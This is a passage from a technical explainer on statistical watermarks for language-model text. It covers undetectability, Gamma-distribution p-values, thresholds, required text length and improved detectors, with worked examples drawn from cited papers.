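|Pr[A outputs 1 with the watermark] − Pr[A outputs 1 without it]| ≤ negl(λ),

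where negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than any power of 1/λ. Unlike the levels below it, this doesn't require the two distributions to be equal. It only requires that no efficient test can tell them apart.

Undetectability also rules out any loss of quality that a program could measure efficiently, because that program could distinguish the watermarked model from the unwatermarked one. Mantri and Wang therefore use undetectability as a stand-in for quality, which is hard to define directly.

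A watermark fails this test if it makes the model give the same answer to the same prompt. Gao and Wang explain that an attacker can send one open-ended prompt twice and compare the answers. An unwatermarked model would almost never write the same long answer twice.

Christ and colleagues avoid this by making the window long enough that it practically never recurs. They measure its length by empirical entropy, which for a text x is

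−log₂ P(x),

where P(x) is the model's probability of writing x. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024), a later paper by Christ and Gunn, describes it as the number of random bits needed to draw that text. In the weather sentence, "grey" adds 1 bit, "overcast" adds 1.74 and "wet" adds 2.32. A word with probability 1 adds nothing. The average over all the texts a model might write is the ordinary entropy, here in bits.

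The scheme treats the model as writing bits, since any token can be coded as a string of them. It has three steps:

1. The model writes normally, without a watermark, until the text has accumulated enough empirical entropy. An example in the authors' slides uses 40 bits.
2. The text up to that point becomes the seed.
3. For each later position i, the pseudorandom function computes a number u_i from the key, the seed and i. If the model gives a 1 the probability p_i, the sampler writes 1 when u_i is below p_i and 0 otherwise.

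Because its input includes the position i, the function never gets the same input twice within an answer. Two answers share inputs only if they have the same seed. If the seed contains 40 bits of empirical entropy, the model had at most a 2^(−40) chance of writing it, so a second answer to the same prompt has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of repeating it. That isn't low enough for a large service. A million answers to one prompt contain about 500 billion pairs, so the probability that some pair shares a seed could be as high as 37%. Requiring more bits makes this probability negligible but lengthens the unmarked opening.

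This shows that a watermark with a short fixed window is far from undetectable. If every token carried 1.49 bits of entropy, like the choice in the weather sentence, a window of three tokens would contain about 4.5 bits, and 40 bits would take 27 tokens. With a fixed window of 27 tokens, only about 5% of the scores would survive if 10% of the tokens were replaced. Christ and colleagues therefore describe Aaronson's scheme as undetectable for a single token, or for many tokens only under a strong assumption about the text's entropy.

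To make the watermark detectable in excerpts, their full scheme divides the text into blocks with enough entropy and uses each block as the seed for the next. The detector doesn't have the language model, so it can't calculate where the blocks begin and end. It has to try the possible positions, which takes considerably more time.

### Why entropy is necessary

Undetectability doesn't require open-ended text. If the model's answer never accumulates enough entropy, the scheme leaves it unmarked, so a test has nothing to find. Entropy becomes necessary when the watermark must also be detectable.

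*Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) points out that Christ and colleagues proved this for any undetectable scheme. To see why, suppose someone asks the model to repeat a given sentence. An undetectable watermark must leave the sentence unchanged, because a changed word would reveal the watermark. If the detector flagged that sentence, it would also flag the same sentence when a person wrote it independently, so it must let the sentence pass even when the model wrote it.

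High average entropy isn't enough to guarantee detection either. Gao and Wang describe a model that writes one fixed string half the time and something highly varied otherwise. Its average entropy is high, but the fixed string can't carry a usable watermark. A detection guarantee therefore has to depend on the empirical entropy of the particular answer.

The total entropy required also grows with text length. In Gao and Wang's version, an unmarked text of T bits has an average score of T, and the detector flags scores of at least T + λ√T. A watermark raises the average score by the text's total entropy in nats. This entropy must therefore exceed roughly λ√T, so a text four times as long needs twice as much entropy.

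### From theory to use

The design that gives the scheme its guarantee also makes it fragile. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that replacing any token in one block destroys the watermark in the next, because the detector can no longer reconstruct the seed. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) adds that the scheme lacked experimental validation and that slow generation could make it impractical. The paper suggests a compromise based on Aaronson's scheme that keeps the short window but uses the key only if the last h tokens had enough entropy. This leaves more tokens unmarked, but it hides the watermark better because the paper's own tests for finding watermarks from outside rely on prompts that leave the model few choices.

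Pseudorandom codes, which Christ and Gunn introduced, address the fragility. They produce strings of bits that look random to anyone without the key, but that a detector with the key can recognise even after a certain share of the bits has changed. Gao and Wang show how to use such a string r for a model that writes bits. Suppose the model gives a 1 the probability p, with p at least 1/2. If the code bit is 1, the sampler writes 1. If it is 0, the sampler writes 1 with probability 2p − 1. The overall probability of a 1 is

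½ · 1 + ½ · (2p − 1) = p,

so the model's distribution stays the same. At p = 1/2 the text copies the code bit exactly, and at p = 1 it ignores it. To the detector, a forced choice therefore looks like an error in the code, and the code can correct only a limited number of them.

*Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) applies such codes to whole tokens with secret random functions that assign a 0 or a 1 to each token in the vocabulary. It proves that the watermark is undetectable for any generative model, however little entropy the model's answers have, because the code bits always look random.

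## Scoring a text and testing the total against a Gamma distribution

The detector combines the keyed values of the tokens in a text into one total, then calculates how often text written without the key would reach that total by chance. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the text into tokens with the model's tokenizer.
2. For each token from position h + 1 onwards, it feeds the key, the window and the token to the pseudorandom function, which returns the keyed value r.
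3. It converts each r into a score, s = −ln(1 − r).
4. It adds up the n scores to get the total S.
5. It computes the p-value, which is the probability that a Gamma(n, 1) random variable exceeds S.

In the weather sentence, "overcast" had a keyed value of 0.80, so its score is −ln(0.20) = 1.61. If the text had continued with "grey" (0.60) or "wet" (0.30), the score would have been 0.92 or 0.36.

The number n counts only scored tokens. The detector skips the first h tokens and any token it has already scored after the same window, since a repeat would get exactly the same score. The interactive demo *What is LLM watermarking?* therefore shows the total number of tokens and the number of scored tokens separately.

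### The distribution of the total without the key

In *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, Su, Wang and Zhao (2026) use the null hypothesis that each token in the text is independent of the keyed values at its position. Under this hypothesis, the token's own keyed value r is uniform between 0 and 1.

The watermark test doesn't use a model of human writing, so as long as the independence assumption holds, its false-positive rate doesn't depend on who wrote the text or how predictable it is. By contrast, AI-text classifiers, which learn to recognise machine writing from examples, often flag the work of non-native English speakers as machine-written, as Goldwasser points out in *Watermarking Large Language Models*.

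If r is uniform, so is 1 − r. The score −ln(1 − r) therefore follows the same exponential distribution with rate 1 as −ln(r) did in the race:

P(s > x) = e^(−x).

In an unmarked text, a token's score has a mean and variance of 1. About 63% of the tokens score below 1, and about 5% score above 3.

To get the distribution of a total, start with two tokens. Their scores add up to x if the first is some y between 0 and x and the second is x − y. The density of the total is therefore

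∫ e^(−y) · e^(−(x−y)) dy = x·e^(−x),

with the integral running from 0 to x. Each further token adds another integration and raises the power of x by one. For n independent scores, the density is

x^(n−1) e^(−x) / (n − 1)!,

which is the density of the Gamma(n, 1) distribution. Means and variances of independent scores add up, so the total has mean n and variance n. An unmarked text with 200 scored tokens has an expected total of 200 and a standard deviation of √200, or 14.1.

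*TextSeal2* notes that this result is exact if the pseudorandom function is ideal and each window-token pair is counted only once. The test is therefore valid for short texts as well as long ones.

### Calculating the p-value

The p-value is the survival function of the Gamma distribution at the observed total, meaning the probability that an unmarked text would get a higher total. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* writes it as Γ(n, S)/Γ(n), where Γ(n, S) is the upper incomplete gamma function, the integral of x^(n−1) e^(−x) from S to infinity. Because n is a whole number, this equals a finite sum:

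p = e^(−S) · Σ S^j / j!, with j running from 0 to n − 1.

We can explain the sum by treating the scores as waiting times between buses that arrive at random, one per minute on average. The total of n scores is then the arrival time of the nth bus, which exceeds S exactly when fewer than n buses have come by time S. The number of buses by then follows a Poisson distribution with mean S, so the probability of exactly j buses is e^(−S) S^j / j!. Adding these probabilities for j = 0 to n − 1 gives the formula.

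For two tokens with a total of 5, the calculation fits on one line:

p = e^(−5) · (1 + 5) = 0.00674 · 6 = 0.040.

Such a total could come from "overcast", which scores 1.61, and a second token with a keyed value of 0.966, which scores 3.39. An unmarked token has a keyed value of at least 0.80 with probability 0.20, and one of at least 0.966 with probability 0.034. The probability of reaching both of those values is the product, 0.0067, or e^(−5). Many other pairs of scores also add up to 5 or more, and the factor of 6 accounts for them.

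*TextSeal2* reports a total of 23.9 from ten scores and a p-value of 4.6 × 10^−4 for the sentence "The cat sat on the floor and fell asleep in the sun." The average score is 2.39, compared with 1 for unmarked text. If a person had written the sentence, a total this high would occur about once in 2,200 cases. Entering 23.9 into the formula gives a slightly different p-value, 4.5 × 10^−4, because the total is rounded to one decimal place.

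Evaluating the sum term by term fails for long texts. In the standard 64-bit number format, e^(−S) becomes zero once S passes about 745, and the terms it should multiply become too large to store. Statistics libraries provide the survival function directly and avoid both problems. Subtracting the probability of a lower total from 1 is also a mistake, because every p-value below about 10^−16 comes out as zero.

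### Why the normal approximation overstates the evidence

The total is a sum of many independent scores, so for long texts its distribution approaches a normal distribution with mean n and variance n. Some early detectors therefore used a z-test. They computed

z = (S − n)/√n

and looked up the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For 200 scored tokens and a total of 260, z is 60/14.1 = 4.24. The table compares the resulting p-value with the exact one, along with the two earlier examples:

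| Scored tokens n | Total S | Exact (Gamma) | Normal approximation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 23.9 | 4.6 × 10^−4 | 5.5 × 10^−6 |
| 200 | 260 | 4.75 × 10^−5 | 1.1 × 10^−5 |

Under the normal approximation, about one in 90,000 unmarked 200-token texts would have such a total by chance. The correct figure is about one in 21,000. For the ten-token sentence, the approximation is wrong by a factor of about 80.

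A single token's score can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit. One token with a keyed value of 0.999 adds 6.9 to the total, and no token can subtract from it. High totals are therefore more common than a symmetric bell curve predicts. This asymmetry shrinks slowly as the text gets longer, and it matters most far out in the tail, where a detector designed to avoid false positives sets its threshold.

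*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* tested this by scoring 100,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each under ten different keys, which gave a million results for unmarked text. Earlier papers had checked their false-positive rates on only about 500 texts. The z-test flagged many more passages than its stated rate allowed. Switching to the exact distribution reduced the excess, and the rest came almost entirely from repeated windows, which break the assumption of independence.

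### Setting a threshold

An unmarked text's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so flagging every text with a p-value below α gives a false-positive rate of α. Equivalently, the detector can compute in advance the total c that an unmarked text exceeds with probability α, and flag texts with S > c.

The table below lists the thresholds for 200 scored tokens. The last two columns give the threshold from the normal approximation and its actual false-positive rate.

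| Intended false-positive rate | Correct threshold for S | Same threshold for S/n | Normal threshold for S | Its real false-positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 234.4 | 1.172 | 232.9 | 1.3 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 246.6 | 1.233 | 243.7 | 1.8 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 274.6 | 1.373 | 267.2 | 7.5 in 1,000,000 |

Lowering the false-alarm rate α from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the total needed to flag a text by only about 17%. The choice of α depends on how much harm a wrong accusation would do and how many texts the detector will check.

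Some programs report the average score S/n instead of the total. For unmarked text, it has mean 1 and variance 1/n. The test is the same if the threshold is also divided by n. The average is easier to compare between texts, but the threshold still has to depend on length. A detector that used 1.172, the 1% threshold for 200 tokens, for every text would flag about 12% of unmarked texts with 50 scored tokens and about one in eight million with 1,000. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the threshold must be 1.36 at 50 tokens and 1.075 at 1,000.

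The MarkLLM toolkit uses the same test statistic. Pan and colleagues write the score as ln(1/(1 − r)), which equals −ln(1 − r), and their detector compares the sum with a threshold. For experiments, the user can enter a target false-positive rate, and the toolkit finds the threshold that produces it on a sample of unmarked texts. With another setting, it searches for the threshold that best balances missed watermarks against false alarms.

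In the toolkit's published tests, that sample had 200 texts, so a false-positive rate of 1% corresponds to two false alarms. The sample can't show whether a stricter threshold produces one false alarm in a thousand or one in a million. The Gamma distribution provides thresholds for such rates without a sample, but a sample has the advantage of including the repetition and other irregularities of real texts.

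With a large enough sample, we can check the two approaches against each other. *TextSeal2* scored 10,000 unmarked answers under ten keys each, so about 0.1% of the 100,000 p-values should have fallen below 0.001. The actual share was between 0.08% and 0.13% for the detectors it compared without speculative decoding. The paper still took its final thresholds from the sample to remove the remaining error.

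MarkLLM can also display the individual scores by colouring each token. Scores have no upper limit but a colour scale does, so the program converts each score s to s/(s + 1), which lies between 0 and 1. "Overcast", which scored 1.61, gets 0.62 and a darker colour than "wet", which would get 0.26. The colours help to explain the method but are weak evidence about any single word, because one unmarked token in ten has a keyed value above 0.9 and would be darker than "overcast".

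### What a p-value means

The text and the key are both fixed by the time the detector runs, so the total is fixed too. The p-value is a probability over the keys that could have been chosen. A p-value of 4.6 × 10^−4 means that about 46 in 100,000 random keys would give an unmarked text a total at least as high as the one observed.

It doesn't mean that the text has a 0.046% chance of being unmarked. As with the university's essays, that chance also depends on how common watermarked texts are and how often the detector flags them.

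A p-value also doesn't measure how much of a text came from the model. A long, half machine-written text can have a much lower p-value than a short, entirely machine-written one. A high p-value isn't evidence of a human author either. The text may be too short, the model may have had few choices of words, or someone may have rewritten its output. Even a very low p-value only shows that the words match the key, not who put them there. *TextSeal2* warns against treating a watermark as proof of origin, since determined adversaries may be able to forge it.

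The p-value is also valid only for one test with one key. Some services would like to give each user a separate key, so that they can trace a text to an account. To find the user, the detector tries all M keys and picks the one with the lowest p-value. For an unmarked text, the probability that at least one of M independent keys reaches a p-value as low as p is

1 − (1 − p)^M.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* corrects the lowest p-value for the number of users tested. With 1,000 users, a lowest p-value of 4.6 × 10^−4 becomes 0.37, which is too high to count as evidence of a watermark.

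Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, examine what happens when a service ignores this and keeps the same threshold as its number of users grows. More and more unmarked texts exceed the threshold, and raising it to compensate means missing more watermarked texts. They propose dividing the positions in a text into two groups. At some positions, the sampler uses a key that all users share, and the detector tests only these positions to decide whether the text is watermarked. At the others, the sampler uses the individual key, and these positions serve only to identify the user. The watermark test then involves a single key, whatever the number of users, but it uses fewer tokens.

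Testing the same text repeatedly as it grows causes a similar problem. A detector that checks a stream of text after every token and stops at the first p-value below 1% will flag more than 1% of unmarked streams, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Su and colleagues replace the p-value with an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value on unmarked text is at most 1 no matter when the detector stops. The probability that it ever reaches 100 on such text is at most 1%, so the detector can check it after every token.

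### Why the score uses a logarithm

The detector could add up the keyed values, since they are higher on average in watermarked text. For unmarked text, their sum has mean n/2 and variance n/12.

The disadvantage of r itself is that it barely distinguishes a high value from an extreme one. Going from 0.9 to 0.999 adds only 0.099 to the sum of keyed values, less than going from 0.4 to 0.5. But an unmarked token exceeds 0.9 one time in ten, and 0.999 only one time in a thousand. The score −ln(1 − r) reflects this difference:

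| Keyed value r | Share of unmarked tokens above it | Score s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 4.61 |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 |

A token with keyed value r has a p-value of 1 − r, because that is the probability that an unmarked token has a higher keyed value. The token's score is the negative logarithm of this p-value, and adding the scores is Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent tests.

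Two invented texts of ten tokens each show the effect. In the first, five tokens have a keyed value of 0.99 and five have 0.30. In the second, all ten have 0.645. The keyed values add up to 6.45 in both texts, so a test on the sum gives both a p-value of about 0.06. With the logarithmic score, the first text totals 24.8, with a p-value of 0.00025, and the second totals 10.4, with a p-value of 0.41. A watermark tends to produce the first pattern in a text that mixes open and forced choices, with very high values at the open choices and ordinary ones elsewhere.

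Using −ln(r) would also give an exact Gamma test, with an unusually low total as evidence of the watermark. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* reports that this score detected watermarks less well than Aaronson's. The score is sensitive mainly to keyed values near 0, which watermarked text tends to avoid. Raising r from 0.9 to 0.999 lowers the score by only 0.10.

Neither argument proves that −ln(1 − r) is the best possible score, and other functions of r, or weights for individual tokens, can detect more watermarked text. The main practical advantage of −ln(1 − r) is that its p-value is exact and takes one line of code to compute.

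### Keyed values very close to 1

A token's score grows without limit as its keyed value r approaches 1, so the precision of r matters. Each time the distance between r and 1 halves, the score rises by ln 2, or about 0.69. If r is exactly 1 for even one token, the total score is infinite, the p-value is zero, and the detector flags the text.

Rounding alone can cause this. Suppose the pseudorandom function returns a finely spaced number and the program stores it in the 32-bit format. Every value above 1 − 2^−25 rounds to 1, which affects about one unmarked token in 34 million, or about one unmarked 500-token text in 67,000. A detector with an intended false-positive rate of one in a million would then produce about 15 times as many false alarms from rounding as from chance.

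Coarse functions avoid infinite scores but limit the maximum score. The largest value of the earlier TextSeal function was 8190/8191, according to *TextSeal2*, so the highest possible score was ln 8191, or about 9.01. This limit lowers the average score of unmarked text by less than 0.1%, but also caps the scores of rare tokens in watermarked text.

With 53 bits, r can come within about 10^−16 of 1, so the highest score is about 37, far above any score in a normal text. The program has to keep r in the 64-bit format until it takes the logarithm.

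## How much evidence each token gives and how long a text must be

In unmarked text, a token's score −ln(1 − r) averages 1. In watermarked text it averages more than 1, and the excess depends on how spread out the model's next-token probabilities were. The detector succeeds once the total excess over the text clearly exceeds the random variation in the total score. The average score of a watermarked token therefore determines how long a text must be to be detected.

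### The average score of a watermarked token

Suppose first that K candidates are equally likely. The one with the highest keyed value wins, and it also has the highest score. Each candidate's score is an independent exponential random number with rate 1, so the winner's score is the largest of K such numbers.

Its average is easiest to find with light bulbs. Imagine K bulbs, each with an exponential lifetime of one year on average. The first failure comes after 1/K years on average, because any of the K bulbs may fail. Exponential lifetimes are memoryless, so the next failure takes another 1/(K − 1) years, and the last bulb lasts one further year. The longest lifetime therefore averages

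H(K) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K.

This is the Kth harmonic number. (H without brackets still means entropy.) A forced token has K = 1 and an average score of 1, the same as in unmarked text. With two equally likely words the average is 1.5, and with ten it is 2.93.

For unequal probabilities, recall that the keyed value of a winning token v follows the Beta(1/p_v, 1) distribution. If 1/p_v is a whole number, this is the distribution of the largest of 1/p_v uniform numbers, so the average score is H(1/p_v). *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* covers all other cases by integrating by parts:

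∫ (1/p_v) r^(1/p_v − 1) · (−ln(1 − r)) dr = ∫ (1 − r^(1/p_v))/(1 − r) dr,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. When 1/p_v is a whole number K, the fraction on the right equals 1 + r + … + r^(K−1), which integrates to the harmonic sum. For other values, the integral defines H(1/p_v). "Overcast", with a probability of 0.3, has H(3.33) = 1.92, which lies between H(3) = 1.83 and H(4) = 2.08.

Token v wins with probability p_v, so the average score at a position is

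E[s] = Σ p_v H(1/p_v).

For "grey", "overcast" and "wet", this gives 0.5 · 1.50 + 0.3 · 1.92 + 0.2 · 2.28 = 1.78.

### Aaronson's entropy bound

The exact average depends on every candidate's probability. A simpler lower bound uses only the entropy:

E[s] ≥ 1 + (π²/6 − 1) · H.

The constant π²/6 − 1 is about 0.645, so each nat of entropy raises the average score by at least 0.645. For the weather sentence, with 1.03 nats, the bound is 1.66 and the true average is 1.78.

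The bound follows from an inequality for a single token:

H(1/p) − 1 ≥ (π²/6 − 1) · ln(1/p).

Both sides are zero at p = 1. As ln(1/p) grows, the right side rises at a constant rate of 0.645 per unit, while the left side starts at that rate and then rises faster, at a rate approaching 1. The left side is therefore larger for every p below 1. Multiplying by p_v and summing over all candidates turns the right side into 0.645 times the entropy.

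In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson said that the proof of his bound on the number of tokens needed involved the digamma function ψ, factors of π²/6 and the Euler–Mascheroni constant γ (about 0.577). Both ψ and γ appear in the general formula for harmonic numbers, H(x) = ψ(x + 1) + γ. Sander and colleagues credit the bound to Aaronson and Kirchner. The published proof in *Three Bricks* gives a weaker form, which counts −p ln p only for the token that appears. If "overcast" appears, that is 0.36 nats instead of 1.03.

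| Candidates at one position | Entropy (nats) | Average score | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One forced token | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.056 | 1.048 | 1.036 |
| Two equally likely | 0.69 | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| "Grey", "overcast" and "wet" | 1.03 | 1.78 | 1.66 |
| Ten equally likely | 2.30 | 2.93 | 2.49 |
| A hundred equally likely | 4.61 | 5.19 | 3.97 |

In these examples, the actual excess is between 0.72 and 0.91 per nat.

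### From scores to text length

Over n scored tokens, the watermark adds n times the average excess to the total. The standard deviation of an unmarked total grows only as √n, so even a very small excess becomes detectable if the text is long enough.

Take a text in which the model chooses between two equally likely words at every position. Suppose we want to detect 90% of such texts at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Under the normal approximation, the threshold lies 3.09 standard deviations above the unmarked mean, and it must lie 1.28 standard deviations below the watermarked mean. The watermarked scores have a variance of 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, so the condition is

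n + 3.09√n = 1.5n − 1.28√(1.25n).

This gives √n = 9.05, or about 82 tokens. The correct Gamma threshold is higher and raises the requirement to about 93 tokens. At that length, the total averages 93 for unmarked text and 139.5 for watermarked text, and the threshold is 125.7.

The same calculation for other texts, again with the Gamma threshold, gives very different lengths:

| The model's choices | Average excess per token | Tokens needed |
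| --- | --- | --- |
| The three weather words at every position | 0.78 | 42 |
| Two equally likely words at every position | 0.50 | 93 |
| Two equally likely words at one position in ten, the rest forced | 0.05 | 7,800 |
| Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 at every position | 0.048 | 8,700 |

If only one position in ten is an open choice, the excess is a tenth as large. Because the noise grows as √n, the text must be roughly a hundred times longer to compensate. The exact factor is 84, mainly because the Gamma correction matters less in long texts.

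Most of that extra length comes from noise, because the forced tokens carry no signal but each adds its own random variation to the total. If the detector could identify the open positions and score only those, it would need 93 of them, or 930 tokens of text. Some of the improved detectors reduce this noise by giving less weight to predictable tokens.

A stricter threshold increases the required length comparatively little. For text with two equally likely words at every position, lowering the false-positive rate from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the required length from 93 tokens to about 180.

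These relationships combine into a general rule. Lattimore (2026), in *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking*, attributes to Aaronson the result that detection succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, at a false-positive rate of δ, once n is at least of order

ln(1/δ) / (average entropy)².

The logarithm comes from the normal distribution, where the probability of exceeding the mean by z standard deviations falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), so z² grows in proportion to ln(1/δ). The required length n is proportional to z² divided by the square of the excess, and the excess is at least 0.645 times the average entropy. Halving the average entropy can therefore quadruple n.

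The inverse-square rule comes from this scheme and its analysis, and other designs can need fewer tokens. In *Towards Optimal Statistical Watermarking*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved that, if every token comes independently from the same distribution, the best possible watermark needs a number of tokens of order (1/h) ln(1/h), where h is the average entropy. When h falls from 0.1 to 0.01 nats, the number of tokens needed grows 100 times under the inverse-square rule and 20 times under theirs. Lattimore's test also needs fewer tokens in theory than Aaronson's sum, and it uses the same sampler.

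### Code, facts and short replies

In code, the syntax and the names already in use determine most of what comes next, and in factual answers the names and dates are almost fixed. Both kinds of text are therefore closer to the bottom rows of the table above than to the top ones.

A short reply may not provide enough evidence to detect the watermark. A 20-token reply with a window of three tokens gives 17 scores. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their total must exceed 32.6, an average of 1.92 per scored token, which is more than the weather sentence provides. If the next word were as uncertain at every position as it is in that sentence, the detector would flag only about 30% of such replies. With two equally likely words at each position, it would flag about 7%.

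A better detector can't remove this limit entirely. Consider a question that a model answers with the single word "Paris" 95% of the time. A person might give the same answer, so a detector with a false-positive rate of α may flag "Paris" for at most a share α of all keys. With α = 0.1%, it must therefore miss at least 94.9% of the model's replies. Huang and colleagues prove the general version. If P(x) is the probability of a complete answer x, the lowest possible miss rate for a watermark that preserves the distribution of answers is

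Σ (P(x) − α), over all answers x with P(x) > α.

This holds even for a detector that has the model and the prompt. If only one answer is possible, the miss rate is 1 − α, so the detector flags watermarked answers no more often than unmarked ones.

One response to low entropy is to create more choice. *WaterMax*, by Giboulot and Furon, notes that raising the temperature increases entropy but lowers quality. Their scheme uses more computation instead. In its simplest form, the model writes several complete drafts and outputs the one with the lowest p-value. With m independent drafts and a false-positive rate of α, the detection rate is 1 − (1 − α)^m, whatever the length of the text. At α = 0.1%, reaching 90% takes about 2,300 drafts, so the practical version selects among drafts of one short passage at a time. Selection doesn't help if the drafts are all the same, as when the only sensible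 reply is "Paris".

### Measured detection rates

*Three Bricks* tested the plain EXP watermark in 2023 on answers from Guanaco-7b, a chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA model. The answers averaged about 150 scored tokens. With a window of four tokens and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, the detection rate was 43% at a temperature of 0.8, 59% at 0.9, 71% at 1.0 and 80% at 1.1. The rise fits the theory, since a higher temperature increases the entropy that the watermark depends on.

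More recent measurements come from *TextSeal2*, which uses the same race but mixes fresh random noise into the keyed values. At the setting used for most of these measurements, the key determines about 64% of a typical choice and the noise the rest. The plain scheme should therefore detect somewhat more of the same kinds of text.

| Text | False-positive rate | Share detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
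| ELI5 explanations, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1% | 64% at 100 tokens, 90% at 200 |
| ELI5 explanations, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1% | 63% at 100 tokens, 91% at 200 |
| ELI5 explanations, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1% | 36% at 100 tokens, 71% at 200 |
| ELI5 explanations, temperature 0.7 | 0.1% | 22% at 100 tokens, 56% at 200 |
| Long prose, Qwen3.5-9B | 1% | 98–100% at 256 tokens |
| MBPP Python programs, Qwen3.5-9B | 1% | 47% at 128 tokens, 55% at 256, 60% at 512 |
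| AIME mathematics, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1% | 4% at 256 tokens, 11% at 512, 24% at 1,024, 41% at 2,048 |

Llama, from Meta, and Qwen, from Alibaba, are families of models with public weights. The explanations, programs and mathematics used a temperature of 1, except in the row for 0.7.

Detecting the watermark takes far more text in mathematics than in explanations. A detection rate of 41% at 2,048 tokens would correspond to an average excess of only about 0.065 per token if all the AIME answers were alike. These answers were also generated with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to check, but this lowered detection on explanations by only 2 to 4 percentage points. Detection on the Python programs improves little beyond 256 tokens because most of them end before the 512-token limit.

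The detection rate depends on the model as well as the subject. At 200 tokens, the detector found 91% of the explanations from the smaller Qwen model and 71% of those from the larger one, perhaps because the larger model's next word is more predictable. A rate measured on one model therefore does not reliably predict the rate for its successor.

Average scores also overstate how reliably a detector works. When *TextSeal2* generated explanations with speculative decoding, the tokens scored about 1.39 on average. If every answer had that average, the detector would catch roughly 97% of 200-token answers at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but it caught 87%. Some answers probably left the model far fewer choices than others, and high scores in one answer don't help detect another. To catch nearly all texts, a service therefore needs them to be longer than a calculation from the average entropy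 suggests.

### The ceiling on evidence

The length calculations so far apply to one particular score. A more general measure of evidence is the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of an observation's probability with the watermark divided by its probability without it. Its average over watermarked text, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the evidence per token in nats.

The key's influence over the choice of token limits how much evidence the token can give. In the plain EXP scheme, someone who knows all the keyed values and the model's probabilities can predict the token exactly, so the key removes the token's entire entropy. If the sampler adds fresh noise, the key removes only part of it. *TextSeal2* proves that in any distortion-free scheme, the evidence in the winning token's keyed value is less than the entropy the key removes, unless both are zero. The proof treats the entropy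 removed as the information that the keyed values and the token share. The detector uses one number computed from them, and the computation can't add information.

When two words are equally likely, a token can give at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of evidence. A detector with the model and all the keyed values could reach this limit. If the key selects "grey", for example, the watermarked model writes it with probability 1, while an unmarked copy of the model writes it with probability 1/2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2 at every such position.

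Aaronson's detector knows only the keyed value r of the word in the text. With the watermark, r has density 2r, and without it the density is 1. The average evidence is

∫ 2r ln(2r) dr = ln 2 − 1/2 = 0.19 nats.

So r alone retains 28% of the 0.69 nats. Suppose "grey" is chosen with a keyed value of 0.40 because the other candidate has 0.30. A detector that uses both values counts this as full evidence for the watermark, but one that uses only the 0.40 gets a ratio of 0.8, which is slight evidence against it.

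For a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, a useful guide to the evidence needed is ln 1000 = 6.9 nats. A text reaches that total in ten tokens at 0.69 nats per token, or 36 tokens at 0.19 nats. The formula from Huang and colleagues agrees with the ten-token figure. Ten choices between two equally likely words produce 1,024 possible texts, each with a probability just below 0.1%, so the best possible test would miss none of them. Aaronson's sum needs 93 tokens for 90% detection, partly because it ignores the candidates that weren't chosen and partly because −ln(1 − r) is not the log-likelihood ratio for this kind of text.

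The share lost is smaller when the choice is wider:

| Candidates | Entropy (nats) | Evidence in r alone | Share retained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two equally likely | 0.69 | 0.19 | 28% |
| "Grey", "overcast" and "wet" | 1.03 | 0.35 | 34% |
| Ten equally likely | 2.30 | 1.40 | 61% |
| A hundred equally likely | 4.61 | 3.62 | 79% |

With K equally likely candidates, the loss is 1 − 1/K nats, so it never exceeds one nat. This is a small part of the available evidence when the choice is among a hundred words, but most of it when the choice is between two. Predictable text therefore gives little evidence, both because it has little entropy and because the detector recovers a smaller share of that entropy.

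Adding noise increases the share of the removed entropy that r retains as evidence, but reduces the total evidence per token. For eight equally likely tokens, the plain scheme removes all 2.08 nats of entropy, and r retains 1.20 nats (58%). At a much weaker setting in *TextSeal2*, the key removes only about 0.31 nats, and r retains 85% of that, or 0.26 nats per token.

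## Detectors that improve on the plain sum

Aaronson's detector gives every token the same weight, so forced tokens add noise but no signal. Longer text can even make detection worse. In Su and colleagues' low-temperature experiments with OPT-1.3B, a small public language model, sum-based tests missed slightly more watermarked texts as the texts grew longer, probably because the model had almost no choice of tokens in the later stretches.

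A detector can reduce this noise by replacing −ln(1 − r) with another function of r, which requires only the key. It can also give predictable tokens less weight, but then it needs an estimate of how predictable each token was.

### The best score for the worst case

If the detector knew the model's probabilities, it could use the most powerful test based on r. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, shows that this test adds up the tokens' log-likelihood ratios. The density of r in unmarked text is 1, so each token's score is

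ln Σ r^(1/p_v − 1).

In the weather sentence, a keyed value of 0.80 gives 0.59, which is evidence for the watermark, and a value of 0.30 gives −1.00, which is evidence against it.

The detector usually doesn't know p_v. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* therefore assumes only that the most likely token never has a probability above 1 − Δ, for some chosen Δ. It then judges each score function h(r) by its performance against the worst distribution this allows. For long texts, the share of watermarked texts that the detector misses falls at least as fast as e^(−Rn), where

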